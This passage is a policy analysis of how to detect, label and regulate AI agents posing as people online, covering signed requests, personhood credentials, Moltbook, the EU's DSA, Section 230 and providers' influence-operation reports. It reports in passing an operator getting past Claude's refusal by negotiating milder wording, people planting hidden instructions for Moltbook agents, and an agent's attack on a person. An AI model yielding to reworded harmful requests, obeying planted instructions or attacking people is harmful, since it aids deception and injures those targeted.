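A website can also check who runs the software that contacts it. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. The website then uses the public key to verify the signature. One version, called Web Bot Auth, builds on an existing internet standard for signing web messages. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025.

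A valid cryptographic signature is good evidence that a request came from a particular company's agent service. An impostor can copy the name that a browser reports for itself, but can't produce the signature without the private key. The signature usually doesn't show which customer sent the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) explains that an agent may have a local identifier, meaningful only within one organisation's systems, and a global one that others can refer to across the internet. Linking the two would let a forum check with the agent's home system that the agent exists. A person could also formally authorise an agent to act for them.

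Forum readers see none of this unless the platform shows it as a badge. An OpenClaw agent on someone's own computer also doesn't need to sign anything. It can post through an ordinary browser where its owner is already logged in, and the website receives the same kind of request as it would from the owner.

#### Verified operators

Platforms could instead verify whoever is responsible for an automated account. The operator would show a passport or company registration once, and all its agent accounts would display the operator's name or a badge linked to it. Twitter introduced a weak form of this in 2022, with a label that named the human-run account behind a bot. Readers learn little from the label if the human-run account is also anonymous.

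An operator's verified identity, if properly checked, is the most useful signal for someone with a complaint. It also lets a platform act against all of an operator's accounts together. But it doesn't reveal the sponsor if the verified operator is a marketing firm, and a firm could pay someone with no assets to register in its place. It also does nothing about operators who present their accounts as human. Dissidents and others with a legitimate need for anonymity would have good reason to refuse the check. A platform could reduce the danger to them by keeping names private and releasing them only under a court order, but it would then hold a list that governments and hackers want.

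### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford and elsewhere, proposes a credential that shows an account holder is a real person without showing which person. It is meant to avoid collecting names on platforms.

*Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of how to design such systems, identifies three parties: the user, an issuer and the service that the user wants to join. The issuer checks that the applicant is a person who hasn't enrolled before, for example by checking a passport or scanning an iris, and gives them one credential. When the user joins a forum, their device sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. The forum receives a pseudonym that stays the same for that person on that forum but is different everywhere else.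 It can therefore refuse a second account and enforce a ban without learning the person's name. Working schemes exist, such as World ID, which uses iris scans, and each website decides whether to accept them.

The credential would do the most damage to operators who rely on disposable accounts. The operator who loses 600 of 1,000 accounts every evening has $1,770 a day left for replacements after paying for computing, which is plenty when a new account costs $1. If every replacement needs the credential of someone the platform hasn't already banned, the operator loses money once a credential costs more than $2.95. It would also need credentials from 219,000 new people a year.

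That calculation assumes that people will rent out their credentials, which is one of the main objections. Someone short of money might well accept $20 to let a stranger open an account. Issuers can make this less attractive by requiring holders to reconfirm their identity periodically, and holders risk losing their own access to the platform if the renter is banned. These measures raise the rental price but don't stop people from renting. They also help only if the platform catches the accounts, because an operator who is never caught needs to rent each credential only once.

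Privacy is a harder problem. The lecturer might be willing to prove to a forum that she is a person, but less willing to show her passport to an issuer that her government controls. Adler and colleagues reply that the issuer can't trace where she uses the credential, even if it compares records with the forum. If the software works as designed, that strongly protects what she posts. But it doesn't hide that she enrolled, which could attract attention if few people do. Websites may also start demanding a credential for everything once it is easy to ask. A forum could limit that harm by letting people without one post less often.

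Some people would be unable to enrol, for example because they have no passport, live far from an iris scanner or have an eye condition that prevents a scan. Having several issuers that accept different evidence would help and would also reduce the power of any one issuer. However, it would weaken the limit on accounts, since a person with credentials from five issuers could open five accounts on a forum that accepts them all. That seems acceptable, because five accounts are still far fewer than a thousand.

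None of this would expose Dana. An employee of the marketing firm could enrol honestly, open a single account and let the agent post from it. The forum would know that the account belonged to a unique person but would still be wrong about who wrote the posts. Adler and colleagues also suggest that people could use their credentials to vouch for agents acting on their behalf. A version of Dana could then be openly automated and still have a real person vouching for her.

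### Moltbook and false claims to be an AI

All these signals are designed to address the danger of an agent posing as a person. Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, also had people posing as agents.

The site was supposed to admit only agents, each belonging to a person with an account on Twitter (now X), but neither condition was reliably met. Wiz counted the owners and found far fewer of them than agents. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, recounts that 404 Media found a security hole that let people post directly as any agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who got past the site's agent verification to run large spam campaigns and plant hidden instructions for other agents to follow.

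Li tried to measure how much of the site was autonomous. Agents return on a schedule by default, so one left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average but scores about 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

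Li classified 54.8% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as human-influenced, 15.3% as autonomous and the rest as unclear. Shambaugh cited this study for the estimate that people masquerading as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity, though he noted that they might only have prompted their agents. The study doesn't support that estimate, because the 54.8% is a share of accounts rather than activity, and it covers fewer than a fifth of the 55,932 accounts Li observed. The share of activity could be very different, since four accounts, apparently a bot farm, wrote 32% of all the comments.

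Irregular posting also doesn't show that a person typed the words. An owner may have told the agent to post immediately, or the agent may have reacted to an event. An outage can also make a regular schedule look irregular. The site closed for about 44 hours in the middle of the study, and an agent with twenty gaps of four hours and one of 44 would score about 1.4, so the score depends on how the calculation treats the closure.

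Li's best supporting evidence comes from that closure. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular patterns, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular accounts had more attentive owners. Two other possible signs of human involvement, the content of the posts and the owner's Twitter profile, were not significantly linked to timing. Li takes this to mean that they measure different things, but they also don't confirm the classification.

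Dividing these accounts by whether they are "human-influenced" may be a mistake anyway, since people write the files that every agent starts from. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), an interview study of Moltbook users, found that people shaped their agents mainly by setting material, direction and limits, and less by controlling single posts. One user's agent described the arrangement as "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine". An agent that follows a detailed sales brief and posts exactly every four hours would count as autonomous in Li's study, but its posts would still be advertising.

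False claims to be an AI can be persuasive content too. Moltbook's most famous posts, in which agents seemed to found a religion or plot against humanity, drew attention because readers thought machines had written them unprompted. Li found that none of six viral themes clearly began with an autonomous agent. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots showed posts that came from human marketing accounts or had never existed. Signed requests wouldn't stop people from posing as agents, because an agent can sign and post a text that its owner wrote.

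### Which signal helps with which question

Readers' questions about payment are the hardest to settle with technology. Payment happens outside the model, the file and the account, so no software can detect it from them. An agent card or a signed record could name the sponsor, and the signature would make it hard for the signer to deny having made the statement, but the operator would still have to tell the truth. The table assumes that someone can check the signal and that nobody has forged, stolen or rented it.

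| Signal | Is it AI? | Who runs it? | Who pays? | Is there a unique person behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | Probably, at least in part; no mark proves little | No | No | No |
| Content Credentials | Yes, for that file, if the record states it | Only if the signer adds an identity | Only if declared | No |
| Agent identifier | An agent is involved, if registered honestly | Yes, if the registry checked | Only if declared | No, since one person can run many agents |
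| Signed request | An agent service sent it, but a person may have written the text | The service, usually not its customer | No | No |
| Verified operator account | Only if the account is labelled as automated | Yes | No, unless the operator is also the sponsor | No, since an operator can be a company or run many accounts |
| Personhood credential | No, since a person can let an agent post | No, by design | No | Yes, within the limits of one issuer |

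## Where in the chain can the rules be enforced at scale?

Many disclosure laws put their main duties on operators, who are numerous and often anonymous. Regulators could put more of the burden on sponsors, platforms, model providers or the businesses that sell fake accounts. Platforms and model providers are few enough to supervise, but each sees only part of an operation.

| Point in the chain | How many to police | What they can see | Can the law reach them? | Cost to honest users |
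|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Many, but one may be behind thousands of posts | The payment and the brief | Usually, if it has assets in the country | Low |
| Operator | Possibly millions | Nearly everything | Only after someone identifies them | Paperwork and less anonymity |
| Platform | A few dozen large ones, countless small forums | Posts, logins and links between accounts | Yes in the EU, with difficulty in the US | False bans and labels |
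| Model provider | A few large companies | Instructions and drafts, but often not the published posts | Yes, unless the operator runs an open-weight model | A company may read private drafts |
| Account seller | Unknown | The buyer's payment and the accounts | Sometimes, by seizing websites | Almost none |

### Sponsors, operators and account sellers

A regulator that can take action against a sponsor doesn't have to find every account, but it is hard to prove what the sponsor knew. That is why the broadband companies that funded millions of fake net neutrality comments paid no penalties.

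Firms that sell influence make enforcement harder. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes LKM Company, a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The articles took different political sides depending on who was paying. Even after investigating the agency's use of Claude and tracing the sites to it, Anthropic couldn't confirm which customers had commissioned the work.

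Lawmakers could make sponsors responsible for their campaigns regardless of what they knew, as the FTC's Endorsement Guides already do for misleading claims. A sponsor would then have a reason to ask its marketing firm for records. But a small shop that hired a careless firm would be liable for posts it never saw, so the penalty should probably depend on how well it had checked.

A duty on each operator would involve far fewer parties than a duty on each agent, but even Moltbook's roughly 17,000 owners would be too many for a regulator to inspect one by one.

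Account sellers look like a better target for enforcement than their low profile suggests. Honest users hardly ever need to buy accounts in bulk, and sellers have to advertise. In December 2023 Microsoft used an American court order to seize websites belonging to Storm-1152, a group that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. The group's alleged leaders were in Vietnam, but the court could act against websites that relied on American infrastructure. The FTC's ban on selling fake followers and likes is less useful here, because an empty account isn't clearly a follower or a like. Action against sellers also wouldn't stop an agent that can open its own accounts.

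### What the Digital Services Act requires of platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, including harm to elections, public debate and public health. They must consider how inauthentic or automated use of the service adds to those risks, which could easily include networks of undisclosed agents. They must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

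The DSA's systemic-risk duties concern a platform's overall system, so a platform that misses one agent hasn't necessarily broken the law. The DSA also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users post. That protects ordinary users but leaves a lot of room to dispute what counts as an effective measure. A headphone forum with a few thousand members is far too small for the systemic-risk duties to apply.

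The Commission issued its first non-compliance decision under the DSA on December 5, 2025, when it fined X €120 million. It had opened proceedings almost two years earlier, and it based the amount on the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches, according to *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026).

One breach involved X's blue checkmark. The mark once meant that Twitter had confirmed who held an account, but X sold it to subscribers without confirming their identity. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that the badge deceived users and exposed them to scams, including impersonation fraud. The DSA doesn't require platforms to verify anyone, as the Polish regulator UKE points out in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), but it does prohibit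 them from suggesting that they have verified people when they haven't.

This matters for agents because a marketing firm could have bought a badge for Dana, its invented headphone enthusiast, to make her look more real. After the decision, a platform can still sell a badge in the EU, but readers must be able to tell what it means.

The other two breaches were that X's advertising archive was unreliable and not transparent enough, and that X failed to give researchers proper access to public data. Outsiders need such data to check claims like X's count of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. When the Commission announced the fine, it was still investigating whether X does enough against manipulation. It could prove the badge violation largely from X's design, but to prove that a platform's measures against hidden agents are inadequate, it would need some idea of how many agents they miss.

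### Section 230 and agents that a platform runs itself

American law gives platforms much more protection. Section 230, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If an agent posts an invented cure for insomnia on a forum, the agent's operator may be liable, but the forum generally isn't. Section 230 also protects platforms that remove material in good faith, so they can ban agents. But it makes it hard for a state to order such bans, and a federal judge relied on it to strike down California's law requiring platforms to remove election deepfakes.

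Some platform duties may survive Section 230 because they don't depend on what users publish. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit let Santa Monica bar rental websites from processing bookings for homes missing from the city's register. It reasoned that the rule controlled the companies' own transactions and didn't require them to monitor or remove listings. By the same logic, a state might be able to regulate how a platform sells verification badges or paid access for automated accounts. A rule requiring the platform to delete an unregistered agent's comments would be much closer to what Section 230 forbids.

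Section 230 also covers only information from "another information content provider", and the statute defines a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. When a platform's own chatbot replies to users, the platform supplies the model and its instructions, and no other user wrote the reply. Section 230 therefore probably doesn't protect the platform. Justice Gorsuch suggested something similar about AI-generated polemics at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but his remarks weren't a ruling.

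A platform could respond that its chatbot only rearranges what other people wrote, or that the user's prompt produced the answer. This argument is reasonable when a chatbot quotes a post word for word, but weak when the platform has instructed an agent to promote something. The hardest case is a platform that lets users create their own AI characters. The user writes the persona and the platform's model writes the posts, so the user and the platform could both be responsible for the same sentence.

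### The FTC's question about impersonation scams

On September 24, 2026, the FTC (2026) announced that it was considering whether to update its rule on the impersonation of governments and businesses. Truth in Advertising's *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them* explains that the current rule targets the scammers themselves. In its notice, published on October 1, the FTC asks whether search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces should also face rules for their part in these scams.

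According to *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026), the FTC is mainly interested in how platforms optimise advertising, and its announcement contained no specific changes to the Impersonation Rule. In its notice, the FTC argues that platforms "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk" of scam advertisements. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group that supports new rules, gives the example of a Google search for "passport application". The top sponsored result was a private company called Gov+, placed above the State Department's own site. Google's policy is to label such advertisements "Not a government website", but this one had no label.

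TechFreedom's *FTC’s Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230* argues that the approach is unlawful. Whether it is may depend on how much a platform does for the scammer. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused Section 230 protection to LeadClick, an advertising network whose affiliates used fake news sites with invented customer comments, because LeadClick had taken part in the deception. Selecting the audience for an advertisement is less direct involvement than LeadClick's.

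Even a strict new rule might do little about persuasive agents. Dana impersonates neither a government nor a business, and nobody pays the forum to show her comments. An agent that posed as a bank's support desk would fall within the rule's subject matter, but the platform would profit only indirectly from the agent's ordinary posts, which would weaken the FTC's revenue argument.

ArentFox Schiff's *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI* describes an earlier, broader FTC proposal to make AI companies liable if they knowingly let scammers use their tools to impersonate individuals. The law firm thought it would be hard to predict when a company had "reason to know" about such use. Model providers' own reports now give some idea of what they can know.

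### What model providers can see

A platform usually finds a campaign after the posts have appeared, while a model provider may see the operator planning it. Anthropic describes nine influence operations in its September 2026 report, which covers activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It chose notable cases, so they aren't a typical sample. Five of them show the range:

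| Operator | Use of Claude | How Anthropic found it | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul technology company | Software for about 1,000 fake X accounts and for profiling Malaysian voters | Internal detection | Several platforms, but no sign of spread to real communities |
| One person in Bangladesh | Automated fake news in Bengali | Internal investigation | Videos on several platforms |
| Unidentified marketer in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets that imitated grassroots opinion | Tip from OpenAI | One platform, no real audience |
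| Russian-speaking organiser in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, staff contracts and forged documents | Tip from an NGO | Daily radio broadcasts |
| Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Work for a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts, and testimony written for others to give at the UN | Internal investigation | Several social media platforms |

Anthropic found seven of the nine operations through its own work and two through tips. It had evidence that no forum moderator could get, because the operators had put so much in writing. The Emirati operation's standing instructions named senior officials as the intended recipients. Iranian operators used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, but repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institutions they worked for.

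Refusals were less dependable. When Claude identified a document from the Istanbul company as material for political defamation, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building. The company called its product a defence against disinformation, much as IntelEye called its 10,000 accounts research.

#### What a ban achieves

Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information about them with other companies. It says it disrupted several operations before they had built an audience. But the French agency had published thousands of articles before the ban, and most of the articles Anthropic identified had attracted little visible interest. It is therefore unclear whether the ban prevented later success or whether the agency would have had little success anyway.

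Bans don't stop a determined operator from returning. The person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects new ones. The Kenyan case began when OpenAI shared a tip about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's service. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes the return of a Russian operation that the company had exposed a year earlier. The operation was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos.

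A ban also achieves little if the operator didn't need the model much. In October 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts behind the Social Research Center, a supposed research organisation in Latin America. The operators hired local researchers who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT to help forge documents that looked leaked and script fake recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. But they mainly used the model to write internal reports for a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them making campaign content, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

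OpenAI rated this operation Category Five on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far a campaign spreads, where Category One stays within a single community on one platform. This was the highest rating of any operation OpenAI had disrupted, yet AI wrote little of the visible content, as far as OpenAI could tell. Without ChatGPT, the operation's managers would have lost help with office work, but the researchers could have continued.

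OpenAI saw signs linking the operation to Politology, a Russian organisation with roots in the Wagner Group. Anthropic linked the radio campaign in the Central African Republic to Politology too. Each company could remove only the part that used its own model. Sharing evidence helps with this, but not with campaigns on open-weight models that operators run themselves.

Provider monitoring also puts honest users under suspicion. Checks for invented personas will flag novelists, and checks for requests to disguise a writing style will flag the dissident lecturer. The Kenyan operator used the same template for retail brands and politics, so even a trained reviewer could mistake ordinary marketing for a covert campaign, or the reverse. Providers should therefore require more than one suspicious prompt before they ban someone or pass information to the authorities.

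### Do these campaigns change opinions?

In her October 2026 article, DiResta accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but she considers their influence on public opinion unsettled. The providers' reports don't resolve the question, because the Breakout Scale measures how far material spreads, not whether people believe it.

Experiments show that AI-written arguments can shift readers' opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. But most of the covert campaign content that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. These results suggest that a shortage of readers limits covert campaigns more than weak arguments do. If so, platforms can probably do more by limiting the reach of new accounts than model providers can by limiting how much text their models generate.

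Jackson and Hendrix (2026) report in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about, so changing opinions may not be the aim. Researchers at Clemson University followed fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, as they moved through social media and into Google searches. A voter who looks up a false story and rejects it has still spent time on it. This effect is real, but it is a weaker reason to restrict speech heavily than a changed election would be.

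### Rules that need little or no detection

Platforms could also make large numbers of accounts more expensive or less useful without first identifying which ones are agents. A convenient test case is the operator with 1,000 disposable accounts, who loses 600 of them every evening and still makes $1,170 a day.

#### Waiting periods and posting limits

If every new account had to wait a week before posting, the operator, which needs 600 replacements a day, would have to keep 4,200 accounts waiting. At $1 each, they would cost $4,200 once, less than four days' profit. After that, the operator would buy 600 a day as before. The Istanbul company's software already "warmed up" new accounts before using them, and the 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that Meta found suggest that others keep stockpiles too. A waiting period would therefore be little more than a nuisance to such operators.

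Limiting how often accounts can post is more effective. If new accounts could post only once a week, 1,000 of them would produce about 143 posts and earn $286 a day. That is only slightly more than the $230 the operator was spending on computing, although computing would presumably cost less with the agents mostly idle. But a patient operator could stay within most limits. The University of Zurich's 34 accounts each averaged about one comment every two days, and they were very persuasive.

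Wikipedia provides some evidence on how restrictions on new accounts affect honest users. In 2017 and 2018, its English edition tested a rule that stopped people from creating articles directly until their account was four days old and had made ten edits. Researchers found less low-quality material and no clear fall in how many newcomers stayed, and the rule became permanent. The effect on newcomers may be different on forums, because someone with an urgent question about a faulty heater can't wait four days to ask it.

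#### Fees and deposits

A fee applies to every account, including those the platform never suspects. X tried one in October 2023, when it began charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year to post. In the example, an extra dollar per account would cut the operator's daily profit from $1,170 to $570, and a fee above $1.95 would eliminate it. The fee might also keep out people who have no bank card or don't care enough to pay.

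A deposit seems fairer because honest users would get it back. If the platform kept a $5 deposit each time it banned an account, the operator would lose another $3,000 a day. But an operator that was never caught would lose only the use of its $5,000. The platform would also take money from people it banned by mistake. In the earlier example of a platform with a million accounts, the 19,800 people wrongly flagged would lose a total of $99,000 if they were banned. Forfeited deposits should go to someone other than the platform, so that it couldn't profit from false bans. Neither the DSA nor the AI Act requires fees or deposits, so for now platforms would have to adopt them voluntarily unless lawmakers required them.

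#### Registration

Registration works best when someone controls access to the channel. American mobile carriers require businesses that send bulk texts from ordinary phone numbers to register and describe their campaigns, and they block unregistered traffic. A social platform could do the same for software that posts through its official interface. An agent that uses a normal browser could avoid registration, and the platform would have to detect it like any other hidden agent. Registration would still make enforcement easier, because the platform would need to show only that the account was automated, not that its posts were deceptive.

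The EU already has a limited version of this. The AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence how people vote and the public sees their output directly. Providers will have to register such systems in an EU database, but this requirement doesn't apply yet. A system that only sells headphones or comments on vaccines wouldn't be high-risk for this reason.

#### Logs and a reachable contact

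Rules could also require operators to keep a record of what their agents did and why. For an OpenClaw agent, a useful log would contain the published posts, the operator's messages and, because the agent can rewrite its own personality file, every version of that file. Text takes up little space, so storage would cost almost nothing. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but a similar duty for all persuasive agents is only a proposal.

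Logs would be most useful after something went wrong. They could have shown whether MJ Rathbun's operator ordered the attack on Scott Shambaugh. But an operator who expected trouble could delete or falsify them. The law would therefore need to penalize missing records, and a regulator could check any remaining logs against the model provider's data.

A log is useful only if people know whom to ask for it, so the operator would also need a contact who answers complaints and can stop the agent. Readers don't need that person's name. The platform could forward messages and reveal an identity only after a court had weighed the evidence. Shambaugh would then have had a way to reach the operator on the first day, and the lecturer's government would have had no list of operators to search.

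### A company, a hobbyist and a state

When the companies involved are registered, regulators can best enforce the rules against the sponsor or the firm it hires. Both have bank accounts, contracts and a reputation to lose, and they can afford to keep logs. Platforms can supply evidence, but a regulator shouldn't need a perfect detector if a disgruntled employee or an invoice reveals the campaign. Registration doesn't guarantee that a regulator can reach a company, though. French authorities could easily reach LKM Company, but Malaysian authorities would need Turkey's help to act against the company in Istanbul.

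An anonymous hobbyist has no sponsor and perhaps little money, so large penalties are mostly pointless. Platform rules are more useful because they apply before anyone knows the hobbyist's name. A modest posting limit and a contact who answers messages would prevent a good deal of harm without hindering harmless experiments much. A ban by one model provider would do less, because MJ Rathbun's operator already used several and losing one would have been only an inconvenience.

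A foreign state can pay any fee an ordinary user could afford. A $5 charge on 1,000 accounts is trivial for a government, and its officials won't answer a complaint or hand over logs. Platforms can remove its accounts and providers can ban its staff, which slows it down and sometimes exposes who is responsible. But the state may not need fake accounts. The Russian campaign in the Central African Republic reached people through Radio Lengo Songo, a real station on 98.9 FM. The Wagner Group set up and funded the station, according to the investigators who tipped off Anthropic. Listeners would have learned very little from an AI label on the station's scripts.
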